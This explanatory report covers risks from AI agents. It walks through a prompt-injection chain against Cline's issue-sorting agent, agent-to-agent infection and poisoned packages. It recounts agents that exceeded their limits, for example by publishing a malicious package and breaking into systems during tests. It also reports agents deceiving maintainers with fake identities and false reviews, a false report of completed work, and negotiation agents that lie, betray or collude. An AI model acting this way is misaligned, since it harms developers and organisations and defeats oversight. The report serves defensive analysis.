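The best-documented case involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025, its maintainers added an agent running on Claude to sort incoming issues. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw in this arrangement, explains it in *Clinejection* (2026), and Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives Cline's own account. In outline, an attack could go like this:

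1. A stranger opens an issue. Cline's system copies the title into the agent's instructions, where a planted command looks like part of the job.
2. The agent can run commands on a build server, so a stranger whose text it follows can run code there too.
3. The agent's job has no publishing keys and can't change the source code. But it shares temporary storage with the job that builds each night's release, and the stranger's code can leave altered files there.
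4. The nightly job loads the altered files. This job does have the publishing keys, and the attacker copies them.
5. The attacker publishes a new version under Cline's name, and other organisations' computers install it.

Khan tried the opening steps on a copy of the repository, and the agent ran his code every time. Checking only the agent's access to the repository would have raised little concern, because it could only read the code and write to issues.

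He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive reply to that report or several later messages. When he went public on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong key for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the key that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later.

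Rizwan points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code. But people who had asked for a coding assistant got a second agent with wide access to their computers, and whoever held the key could have published something much worse.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from the blog of grith.ai, which counted about 4,000 downloads. The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but couldn't confirm that it was used. Cline's slow response also mattered, because acting on Khan's first report could have removed the agent four weeks before the tampering started.

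Cline responded by removing the agent and deciding that any future automation of this kind would be read-only, with no ability to run commands. The maintainers now have to do the sorting that the agent was meant to do for them. Cline also stopped its release jobs from reusing stored files, which Khan estimates adds a few minutes to each build.

A project that wants to keep such an agent can separate reading from acting with a structured handoff. The agent reads the issue and picks a label from a fixed list, and an ordinary program checks the choice and applies it. Planted text might still cause a wrong label, but it can't trigger a command. But without tools, the agent can't run the project's code to check whether a reported bug is real, which is a large part of what makes it useful. If the handoff includes a free-text summary, planted text can also reach any more powerful agent that reads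 it.

### Poisoned builds and packages

Cline also changed how it publishes. Each release now comes with a cryptographic statement that links it to a specific source code version and build, and there is no longer a long-lived npm key to steal. The February release would have lacked this statement, because someone published it directly with a stolen key. The protection depends on users' tools checking for the statement. The new process also ties Cline to a single build service, so it can't publish to npm while that service is down.

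A release can carry a valid signature and still be malicious if an attacker has changed the build. Between 10 and 12 November 2026, attackers used 4,833 hijacked accounts to plant malicious changes in 8,093 repositories, according to figures from Aikido Security in *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026). In 7,309 of those repositories, the attackers altered existing build scripts.

The attackers first opened almost 62,000 pull requests, each adding a small file of notes, to find out which stolen accounts could write to which projects. About 91% of these requests were still open when Aikido examined them. In a project that receives hundreds of requests a week, another file of notes is easy to overlook. The malicious script then collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys for AI services. The attackers restored the original files, in one project after about 50 seconds, so a maintainer who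 looked only at the current files would have found nothing wrong.

This attack didn't depend on fooling an agent. Earlier in the year, though, two waves of self-spreading malware had used configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which gave the malware more chances to keep running. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026) reports that the first wave compromised more than 170 packages and reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The second wave added a back door to 32 Red Hat packages.

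An agent can also create the poisoned package itself. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. According to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. In one incident, a model called Mythos 5 came across setup instructions that named a nonexistent package, then published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public package registry.

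Anthropic was running a test, but the package was on the real PyPI registry. PyPI's automated defences removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. Willison explains that the package sent the company's credentials back to the agent, and SC Media says the agent used them to get into the company's infrastructure.

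The scanning company had made the same mistake as Cline by running untrusted material where it could reach working credentials. Scanning packages on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing would have prevented the theft. But isolation makes a scanner less thorough, because some malware stays inactive until it finds a network connection or a password.

### Infection from agent to agent

At Cline, the planted text had to fool only one agent, and the attacker could complete the attack with conventional hacking. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) introduced a more worrying possibility, in which the text copies itself. In this cascading infection, one agent reads a malicious instruction and includes it in its own output, a second agent reads that output and does the same, and the instruction spreads through the group like a computer virus. In a shared codebase, the copies could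 travel in comments, commit messages or documentation and reach agents from organisations that never saw the original.

Lee and Tiwari found multi-agent systems highly vulnerable, but they tested models from 2024 or earlier. Later tests, including those in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), give very different success rates for prompt injection. That paper tested 14 attack routes on a system of six agents.

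| Test | What the agents read | How often the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Khan | An issue title, in a copy of Cline's repository | Every attempt, on Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Forever Security, in Help Net Security | A file of standing instructions | Over 90% for Codex, about 50% for Claude Code |
| Radware and the Technion, in Head Topics | The 43 attacks found on GitHub | 8 of 43 on gpt-5.6-luna, none on four other models |
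| *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) | Attacks by 14 routes on six connected agents | 31.2%, or 4.2% with four added defences |

Much of the difference probably comes from how closely the attacks were tailored to their targets. Khan wrote his for Cline's agent. Forever tested a real attacker's file aimed at Codex and wrote its own for Claude Code. The Radware and Technion researchers replayed whatever attacks they had found on GitHub against the same five models. The replayed attacks are a better guide to what a project will usually face, and the tailored ones to what a determined attacker can do. The choice of model also matters. The model the attacks worked on, gpt-5.6-luna, is small and fast, like those projects tend to choose for sorting large numbers of issues. A stronger model would be safer but cost more per issue.

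An infection can spread even at a low success rate if enough agents read each copy. Suppose *m* agents read each copy, and each has a probability *q* of obeying it and posting another copy where *m* more agents will read it. Each copy then produces *mq* new ones on average, and the infection grows if *mq* is greater than 1. Four readers per copy would be enough if *q* were 31.2%, and 24 would be enough if it were 4.2%. These thresholds are probably too low, because the percentages cover attacks of several kinds and an agent can obey an instruction without passing it on. But 24 agents could plausibly read an issue in a popular project. Agents that run on the same model also tend to fall for the same text, so an infection might die out in one project and reach nearly every agent in another.

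Lee and Tiwari propose LLM tagging, a defence that labels messages from other agents so that the recipient is less likely to mistake them for a user's instructions. They found that it significantly reduced the spread of the attack when combined with other safeguards. Tagging is easy within one company, which can add the labels automatically. Across organisations, everyone has to cooperate, and an attacker's agent can leave the label off. A project can instead treat all outside text as untrusted, but its agents will then ignore some legitimate requests from contributors.

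### Pressure on the people who merge

Someone who can't get malicious code past the software can try to persuade the maintainer instead. In July 2026, an agent tried this during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one long sequence.

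The agent found a public project on GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. Willison reproduces AISI's timeline of the incident, which covers about a day and a half. The agent opened a pull request that claimed to fix a crash but contained malicious code. It emailed both maintainers under invented names, hid instructions for coding agents in an issue, and left a fake bot message saying the request had been approved. When another user warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to post a favourable review, timed to look independent. It also replaced the malicious code with a new variant and claimed to have corrected an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The maintainer refused the change.

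AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had not forbidden deception either. In some attempts, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge as intended, though agents broke the rules in some attempts without that fault. It isn't clear how much believing that the people were real affected the agent's choices. iTnews quotes a reasoning trace in which it judged that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI calls the evidence mixed. The commercial versions of these models keep their filters on, so the 10 attempts in 122 are weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

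One agent left accounts and files on GitHub with instructions for using them, and agents in other attempts later found and used them. This resembles a cascading infection because public text passed from one agent to the next. But these agents were all working on the same challenge, so they had a reason to cooperate that a stranger's agent would lack.

A person with the power to say no stopped the attack. AISI admits that several cases were close and depended on people being alert. Letting only humans merge changes takes up maintainers' time, which is already short, and someone working through a long queue will eventually miss something. Counting only listed maintainers' approvals helps, because a good review from a new account then has no effect, but a project with a single maintainer has nobody to provide a second approval. Restricting merge rights also doesn't protect people who try out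 a proposed change before anyone has accepted it. The user who suspected malware ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

An earlier case happened outside the laboratory. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison reported at the time. Shambaugh tells the story in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

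The owner of the account came forward anonymously six days after the post appeared. They described the account as an OpenClaw agent they had set up as a social experiment to fix bugs in scientific software. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was posted, and that when the agent asked about comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking them. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but contained nothing about attacking people.

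Nobody has been able to verify this account. Activity data that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog show the agent working day and night for 59 hours, with the post appearing about eight hours in. That makes it very unlikely that a person was doing all the work, but it doesn't rule out a one-line instruction to retaliate. Shambaugh, who was the target, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. 404 Media was more sceptical, calling it an "alleged" agent and noting how much of the activity on Moltbook turned out to be human.

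Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the agent acted alone or on its owner's orders, because personal attacks are now easy to produce either way. But the difference does matter for choosing a defence. If the agent acted alone, the owner could have prevented the post by requiring approval before anything went public, though that would have meant reading the agent's drafts, which this owner had gone out of their way to avoid. If the owner ordered the attack, an approval step would have changed nothing, and the only remedy would have been to hold the owner responsible.

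That requires knowing who the owner is. This owner stayed anonymous and switched the agent between models from several providers, so that no single provider could see everything it was doing. Shambaugh wants rules that let people trace an agent to its operator and make the operator liable. If such rules applied to every account, they would also end anonymous contributions by people with good reasons to hide their names. GitHub could soften this by keeping operators' identities private unless there was abuse, but it would first have to verify them.

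## Bargaining between a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent

A company that buys under a standing agreement knows who its supplier is, so identity is a smaller problem than it was with the crabby-rathbun agent, whose owner could stay anonymous because anyone can send matplotlib a pull request. But buyer and supplier want different prices, which gives each a reason to mislead the other even without an attacker.

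A buyer's procurement agent and a supplier's fulfilment agent settle the price, quantity and delivery date of an order. A standing agreement between the companies already defines the product, the quality standard and the terms that the agents may vary. A deal might begin when the buyer's agent sees in a stock system that a warehouse will run out of a part in six weeks, and asks for a quote. The supplier's agent checks stock and production capacity, then proposes a price and a date. The two exchange counteroffers until one accepts or gives up. An accepted offer goes into both companies' ordering systems, and the supplier starts to act on it.

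Software already commits company money every day through electronic purchase orders, but on terms that people negotiated beforehand (MACH Alliance, *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s*, 2026), whereas a bargaining agent settles the terms itself.

When two agents bargain under a standing agreement, no formula sets the outcome, and either side can hold out. In an auction, fixed rules turn the bids into a winner and a price, so a bidder chooses little besides a number. In a marketplace, a third party sets the rules, and buyers can switch between many sellers. Bargaining with a person is different too. People get tired and can take offence, but they don't obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's message, as an agent might.

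### What Walmart and its suppliers use

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart started using Pactum's software in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. Pactum's agents bargain within limits that Walmart sets. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* reports that Maersk and Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale, and that the resulting terms are binding. It gives no savings or acceptance rates, so it shows that companies trust these systems with real contracts but not how well the systems bargain. Savings would also be weak evidence of bargaining skill if nobody had time to negotiate these contracts before, since even a poor negotiator would save something.

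Reid and colleagues report that suppliers' negotiators were still human in August 2026, and call agents on both sides a near-term extension of a working system. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which agents negotiated with each other over a legal contract. Suppliers could also use agents without the buyer knowing. A sales manager who receives a long message from Walmart's agent could paste it into a general-purpose assistant and send back the reply. For now, nearly all the evidence on how two agents bargain comes from experiments.

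### Sharing $200,000

Suppose the buyer will pay up to $100 a unit, the supplier will accept $80 or more, and the order is for 10,000 units. At a price of *p* dollars, the buyer gains 10,000 × (100 − *p*) and the supplier gains 10,000 × (*p* − 80). The two gains always add up to $200,000, and the price determines each side's share.

| Price per unit | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|
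| $80 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $86 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| $90 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $94 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| $100 | $0 | $200,000 |

Raising the price from $90 to $94 is an increase of only 4.4%, but it costs the buyer $40,000, or 40% of its gain. An agent that overpays by a few per cent can therefore lose much of the buyer's gain from the deal.

Some theory supports the even split. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two equally placed bargainers would settle on the price *p* that maximises the product of their gains, (100 − *p*)(*p* − 80), which is $90. If another supplier offers the same part at $88, the buyer has no reason to pay the first one more than that, and the middle of the remaining range is $84. That saves the buyer $60,000 compared with $90, and its agent needs no great skill to get it.

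If the supplier's agent learns the buyer's limit, it can quote $99 and refuse to go lower. Accepting still leaves the buyer $10,000 better off than with no deal, while the supplier gains $190,000. If the buyer's agent learns the supplier's limit instead, it can offer $81 and refuse to go higher.

An agent that knows the other side's limit may still not get that price, because the other side can refuse a low offer and wait for a better one. The outcome depends on which side can more easily do without the deal. The MACH Alliance, an industry group for business software, saw this in a prototype it built with one buyer's agent and several suppliers' agents. The suppliers' agents had no reason to walk away, so the buyer's agent could press them without risking the deal. Five identical runs ended exactly at the supplier's lowest acceptable price. The developers then gave each supplier private circumstances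 that could justify a refusal, such as another buyer waiting.

Holding out for a better price also risks losing the deal. A supplier whose limit is $80 a unit earns $10 above that limit by selling at $90, and $14 by selling at $94. If the buyer would certainly have accepted $90, insisting on $94 earns more on average only when the chance of a deal at that price is above 71% (10 divided by 14).

Price is rarely the only term, and an agent that negotiates only on price will miss trades between terms that can leave both sides better off. Suppose that delivering two weeks later would save the supplier $3 a unit and cost the buyer $1. If they agree on the later date and take $2 off the price, each gains $1 a unit. On an order of 10,000 units, that adds $20,000 to the total value of the deal.

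### What makes an agent bargain well

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition at MIT in which 253 people each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent then negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences in their results came from the instructions. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

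The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitive tactics. Warm agents reached deals more often but claimed less of the value in those deals. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they reached. PYMNTS reports that warm agents consistently outperformed ruthless ones, but omits how the value was divided when agents reached a deal.

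Warmth therefore helps most when talks might collapse. Two companies with a standing agreement already expect to trade, so their agents may rarely abandon talks, and a very warm agent could mostly be giving money away. But warmth might also be more useful between such companies, because they will negotiate again and goodwill may help in later talks. The competition tested only single encounters, so its results can't settle the question.

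The agent with the best combined results, NegoMate, owed much of its success to preparation. Its instructions were to work out its priorities, its acceptable price range and the other side's likely aims before the first message, and to keep that analysis private. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were. A human negotiator could prepare the same way, but probably wouldn't do so every time across nearly 400 negotiations.

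In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the market for employees' belongings, some employees asked their agents to be nice and others asked them to start with very low offers. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, which seems to contradict the idea that instructions matter. But a remark about style in a ten-minute interview gives an agent much less guidance than a strategy that an entrant spent days testing. The agents also ran on newer models, which may bargain competently without much advice.

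### Whether the stronger model wins

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine models by having them negotiate the prices of 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. Negotiations could last up to 30 rounds.

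To measure what a weaker model costs its user, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and examined 39 cases in which every pairing they compared had reached a deal. GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models paid 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 than it paid when buying from itself, and they received 7% to 14% less when selling to it. Zhu and colleagues describe this as lower profit, but the figures are differences in price, so the sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger share. In the $90 example, a buyer that paid 2% more would lose $18,000 of its $100,000 gain, and a supplier that received 7% less would lose $63,000.

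The seller's model made much more difference than the buyer's, perhaps partly because of the set-up. Both agents saw the retail price, which was a natural starting point for the seller, so a seller's agent that barely lowered its price would do well against any buyer. The imbalance may be smaller for industrial parts, which often have no public list price.

OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 got slightly worse prices but earned the most in total as a seller. A factory about to run out of a part would probably prefer GPT-4.1's record.

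Project Deal compared newer models in a market for real people's belongings. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and the other two randomly gave each person either Opus or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

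The owners hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A company should be better at spotting a bad price because it can compare an order with earlier ones, but that won't help with a part it has never bought. Anthropic, which ran the experiment, sells both models and charges more for the stronger one, and its volunteers were its own staff.

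So the gap still existed at the end of 2025, at least between a large and a small model of the same generation. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), which tested frontier models in basic bargaining games, likewise argues that exploitable biases remain common even though models have become more capable. None of these experiments compares the leading models released in 2026 with each other. A small supplier can rent the same model as Walmart, and two companies that both pay for a leading model may find little difference between their agents.

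The cost of running models would then determine where gaps appear. When $4 a unit adds up to $40,000, the extra cost of a better model hardly matters. For thousands of orders that are worth a few hundred dollars each and that nobody reads, a company will be tempted to use a cheap model.

### False claims, betrayal and exploits

An agent can gain an advantage by making false claims. Reid and colleagues use the game theorists' term "cheap talk" for an agent misrepresenting its position to secure a deal, and cite simulated trading in which agents bargained in bad faith. If a supplier's agent invents a rival buyer who has offered $97, and the buyer's agent responds by paying $98 instead of $90, the false claim earns the supplier an extra $80,000. The supplier may never have asked its agent to do this, and may even have promised to deal fairly, because the agent can develop its strategy during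 the negotiation.

Some false statements don't seem to serve any strategy. In Project Deal, an agent apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person online. In procurement, a supplier's agent could invent a factory closure in the same way, and the buyer's agent would have no way to tell this from a deliberate lie.

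People bluff about price too, and few buyers expect a supplier to announce its lowest one. A false claim about stock or finished work is more serious because the other side plans around it. In CooperBench, one coding agent reported a completed check that the merged code didn't contain, and a supplier's agent could similarly report a shipment that never happened. One defence is a signed statement from a trusted system that confirms a single fact, such as that at least 10,000 units are in stock, without revealing the full inventory. This works for facts that someone records, but nobody can certify that $94 is really the supplier's final offer.

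Reid and colleagues describe a form of betrayal in which an agent builds trust over time and then defects when the stakes are highest. A supplier's agent might fill small orders faithfully, earning $2,000 on each, and then ship inferior parts on a 10,000-unit order to save $5 a unit. That saves $50,000, as much as 25 more small orders would earn. The buyer can reduce this incentive by paying only after inspection or by increasing order sizes gradually, but both slow trade with honest suppliers.

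Neither the MIT competition nor Zhu and colleagues' experiment could have detected such a betrayal, because each negotiation was independent of the others. Betrayal is probably less likely under a standing agreement than between strangers, since the supplier could lose its reputation and the contract. But that risk deters betrayal only if the supplier monitors its agent closely enough to prevent it.

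There is better evidence that an agent can gain by exploiting a flaw in the other agent. Inject+Voss, the entry that claimed the most value in the MIT competition, used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal their positions. Whenever a counterpart then offered worse terms than it had revealed it could accept, Inject+Voss asked "How am I supposed to do that?", a question taken from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss. Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 4% of the field for counterpart satisfaction, which Vaccaro and colleagues counted against it. A supplier's agent designed only to get the best price this quarter would have no such reason to avoid these tactics.

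The entrant was Taivo Pungas, Pactum's chief information officer. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, he describes methods that needed no technical tricks. He told other agents that he had lost the paper with their offers and asked for the offers again, which often revealed the agents' approximate limits. He also made steadily worse offers while adding absurd gifts, such as bags of chips and wedding invitations, to keep the conversation going until the other agent reached its minimum.

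Pungas concludes that a language model should handle the wording while ordinary software does the arithmetic and checks the limits. Pactum sells negotiation systems, so his conclusion is also a sales argument, but it fits the evidence. The competition used a small model from 2024, so current models may resist his particular tricks better.

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent can stay warm towards a hostile counterpart, or firm when faced with emotional appeals, more reliably than a person can. This should protect a buyer's agent from bullying, but consistency can become a weakness when the same two companies negotiate repeatedly. If the buyer's agent always gives up $1 a round and stops at the same point, a supplier's agent with records of 20 earlier negotiations can work out where that point is. The buyer could vary its agent's approach from one order to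 the next, though this would sometimes mean using a worse one.

### Poor deals that look normal

A bargaining agent can also lose money through its own mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers' agents were supposed to reject any price above their budget. Qwen2.5-7B broke this rule most often, in nearly 12% of cases, while GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did so in 2% to 3%. Some sellers' agents also accepted less than the wholesale cost. A few lines of ordinary code can block all these deals by comparing the price with the limit before the agent commits, but this check doesn't assess whether a price within the permitted range is a good one.

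Some buyers' agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller's agent asked for the budget early and the buyer's agent disclosed it, despite being told not to unless necessary. The seller's agent then based its price on the budget instead of the list price.

Even without such a disclosure, buyers' agents seemed to bargain less hard when their budget was high. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the most generous budget than at the tightest. Part of this difference may arise because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't complete a deal without a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also found agents accepting the first price within their budget, although they had been instructed to get the lowest price possible.

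A company could respond by giving its agent a lower limit than the true one. If the buyer in the example allows $92 instead of $100, the agent has $8 less to give away. But it will also reject a supplier that can't go below $95, unless a person steps in. Tight limits may also lead to long, pointless talks. With low budgets, weaker buyer agents often kept asking for reductions after the seller had named its lowest price, until they ran out of rounds.

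The MACH Alliance's prototype shows how easily a company could miss this kind of loss. Its buyer's agent was allowed to pay up to $94 for a tent. In early tests with no competitive supplier, it paid $91.88 on average, and the full $94 in three of 20 runs. Every deal was within the rules and had a complete record. The developers saw the problem only when they ran the same negotiation many times and compared the prices. A company could run the same test before letting an agent negotiate with a real supplier, although the result depends on how realistic its simulated suppliers are.

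A price can also be so low that it hurts the buyer. PYMNTS describes a hypothetical case from a World Economic Forum article by Rohan Sharma, in which an agent squeezes supplier contracts for small gains until a critical supplier collapses. In the example, a price of $80.50 would look excellent in the monthly figures but leave the supplier almost nothing to cover a late shipment or a rise in the cost of steel.

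### Several suppliers and one buyer

Inviting several suppliers gives the buyer alternatives, but its agent may not use them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. All the models tended to take the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A supplier dealing with such a buyer would gain more by responding faster than by lowering its price.

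Longer lists of options also led to worse choices. When a customer's agent received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 and 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better. They suspect that agents with long lists talked to more unsuitable businesses and accepted their early offers.

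To stop its buyer's agent from accepting offers too early, the MACH Alliance added a rule in ordinary code that blocks the agent from accepting any offer until every supplier has given a final answer. In the standard run, this let the agent choose an offer of $91.68 over one of $92.24, regardless of which arrived first. The rule doesn't improve the offers themselves, though, and the supplier that finished at $92.24 would have gone as low as $86.

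### Collusion without messages

Competition also fails if the suppliers collude. They could explicitly agree to keep prices up, which would leave messages for an investigator to find. They could also collude tacitly, without any messages, because each supplier's agent can learn from prices and results that cutting its price isn't profitable.

Suppose two suppliers, each with a limit of $80 a unit, compete every month for an order of 10,000 units. If both quote $95 and the buyer splits the order, each earns $75,000 a month above its limit. One of them could quote $94, take the whole order and earn $140,000. But if the other responds by cutting its price to almost $80 from then on, neither will earn much in later months. Keeping the price at $95 for just two months would have earned each supplier $150,000. An agent that considers earnings beyond the next month therefore has a reason to keep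 quoting $95, and so does its rival.

The price is harder to hold with more suppliers. With five, each earns $30,000 a month by holding it, so a supplier needs five months to earn more than the $140,000 it would make by undercutting once. Each supplier also has four rivals who might undercut first.

The best-known real case involves German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Reid and colleagues, citing a study by Assad and colleagues, report that margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. The margin is only part of the price, so if a station had been keeping 8 cents a litre, a 36% rise would add about 3 cents a litre to the price.

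Those algorithms weren't language models, but Reid and colleagues also point to simulations in which language-model agents converged on prices above the competitive level. In work by Buscemi and colleagues, GPT-4o agents playing repeated two-player games developed the kind of signalling strategies that hidden collusion would need. This is evidence that the agents could signal to each other, but it doesn't show that they fixed a price.

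Tacit collusion should be more difficult in tenders than among petrol stations. Stations display their prices to everyone, sell nearly the same product and can respond to a rival within hours. Suppliers in a private tender usually can't see each other's bids, may offer different delivery dates or quality, and might wait months for another chance to bid. A losing supplier often won't know whether a rival undercut it or the buyer preferred an earlier delivery, so it doesn't know when to retaliate.

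Agents could remove some of the obstacles to collusion among suppliers. They make it easy to replace one annual tender with weekly negotiations, which gives suppliers' agents more rounds to learn from. When a buyer's agent quotes one supplier's price to get a lower one from another, it also reveals a price that sealed bids would have hidden. And if several suppliers use the same model with similar instructions, their agents may arrive at similar high prices without learning from each other.

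Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring agents' written reasoning for signs of collusion, but a buyer can't read the reasoning of its suppliers' agents. They also warn against training agents to avoid the signs that monitors look for, because that could make collusion harder to detect. Restricting messages to fixed fields makes it harder for agents to collude openly, but they can still collude tacitly through the prices they enter in those fields.

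The buyer controls how often it asks for bids. If it combines 12 monthly orders into one annual contract, a supplier that undercuts its rival wins a whole year's business before the rival can respond. Holding the price would then take two years to pay off instead of two months. But the buyer loses flexibility and much of the benefit of an agent that can negotiate every week.

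## When an agent's agreement binds its organisation

Suppose a buyer's agent accepts a supplier's offer and the buyer's finance manager objects. She might say that nobody authorised the agent to spend that much, that the supplier has misread what the agent agreed to, or that a computer program can't make a contract. Any one of these objections can succeed even if the others fail. An agent can stay within its spending limit and still accept terms that the supplier understands differently. It can also exceed that limit and still bind the buyer to the contract.

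### A limit that changed during the talks

Reid and colleagues use the term "unsanctioned transaction" for a deal that an agent makes without its principal's authority. In their example, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The talks with a seller's agent last several days because of maintenance problems. Partway through, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in its access management system, which records what each user and agent may do. But the agent read its limit only when the talks began, and it agrees to a deal above $10,000.

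If the agreed price was $18,000, the outcome depends on when the agent looks up its limit.

| When the agent looks up its limit | Limit it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the start of the talks | $20,000 | The agent accepts |
| Just before accepting | $10,000 | The agent stops and asks a person |
| Just before paying | $10,000 | The payment stops, but the seller already has an accepted order |

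A lookup just before accepting would therefore have caught the error, although someone could still lower the limit in the moment between the lookup and the acceptance. The company can prevent this by letting the agent only propose an acceptance, while the system that stores the limit checks the price and sends the acceptance itself. But the agent then can't close any deal while that system is down, and a good offer may expire in the meantime.

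An agent that bargains with several suppliers at once can overspend even if each deal is checked against its limit. With a limit of $10,000, it could accept two offers of $8,000. In the MACH Alliance's prototype, the buyer's agent has a single budget for all the deals it is negotiating. For this to work, the system must set aside the price of each accepted deal before it checks the next one.

The prototype also has a kill switch, which ends every live negotiation and cancels permission to pay for any deal that hasn't closed. It can't take back an acceptance that a supplier has already received.

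Another safeguard is having a person approve large purchases. The prototype's threshold was $9,100 for an order of 100 tents. The standard run came to $9,168, so it always stopped for approval. When language models did the bargaining, between 53% and 64% of runs stopped. The developers deliberately chose an awkward threshold, and a real company would probably want fewer interruptions.

The timing of the approval matters more than the exact threshold. As the MACH Alliance describes it, the approval step holds back the payment after the agents have made the deal. A manager who refuses at that point stops the payment but may put the company in breach of contract. Reid and colleagues recommend a review before the agent commits, which is safer but slower.

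### Passing authority from one agent to another

A procurement agent may give part of its job to another agent, such as one that books freight, but no agent should be able to pass on more authority than it has. Suppose a company lets its procurement agent spend up to $10,000, the procurement agent lets the freight agent spend up to $1,500, and the freight agent tells a customs agent it can spend $2,000. The customs agent can still spend only $1,500, because the smallest limit in the chain applies. Other restrictions work the same way. An agent that may buy from only three suppliers can't authorise another agent to use a fourth, and an agent whose authority ends on Friday can't authorise another to make a deal on Saturday.

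This rule doesn't cap the total when one agent delegates to many. Ten agents with $1,500 limits are each below the company's $10,000 limit, but together they could spend $15,000, so they also need a shared budget. A cut to the limit at the top of the chain must also reach every agent below. If the customs agent gets its limit only from the freight agent, and the freight agent last checked on Monday, the customs agent can repeat the error in the server example by relying on an outdated limit.

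### What the other side can check

A supplier normally can't see a buyer's internal limits, but the buyer may dispute an order that exceeds them.

The buyer's agent in the MACH Alliance's prototype makes three checks before it deals with a supplier's agent. It confirms that the supplier's identifier leads to a real cryptographic key, that an issuer it trusts signed the supplier's credentials, and that one of those credentials authorises the agent to commit its organisation. The supplier with the best advertised prices failed these checks, so the buyer's agent never contacted it. Suppliers could check buyers' agents in the same way. A credential like this shows that an agent may make deals but not how large they may be, which suits a buyer that wants to keep its limit secret.

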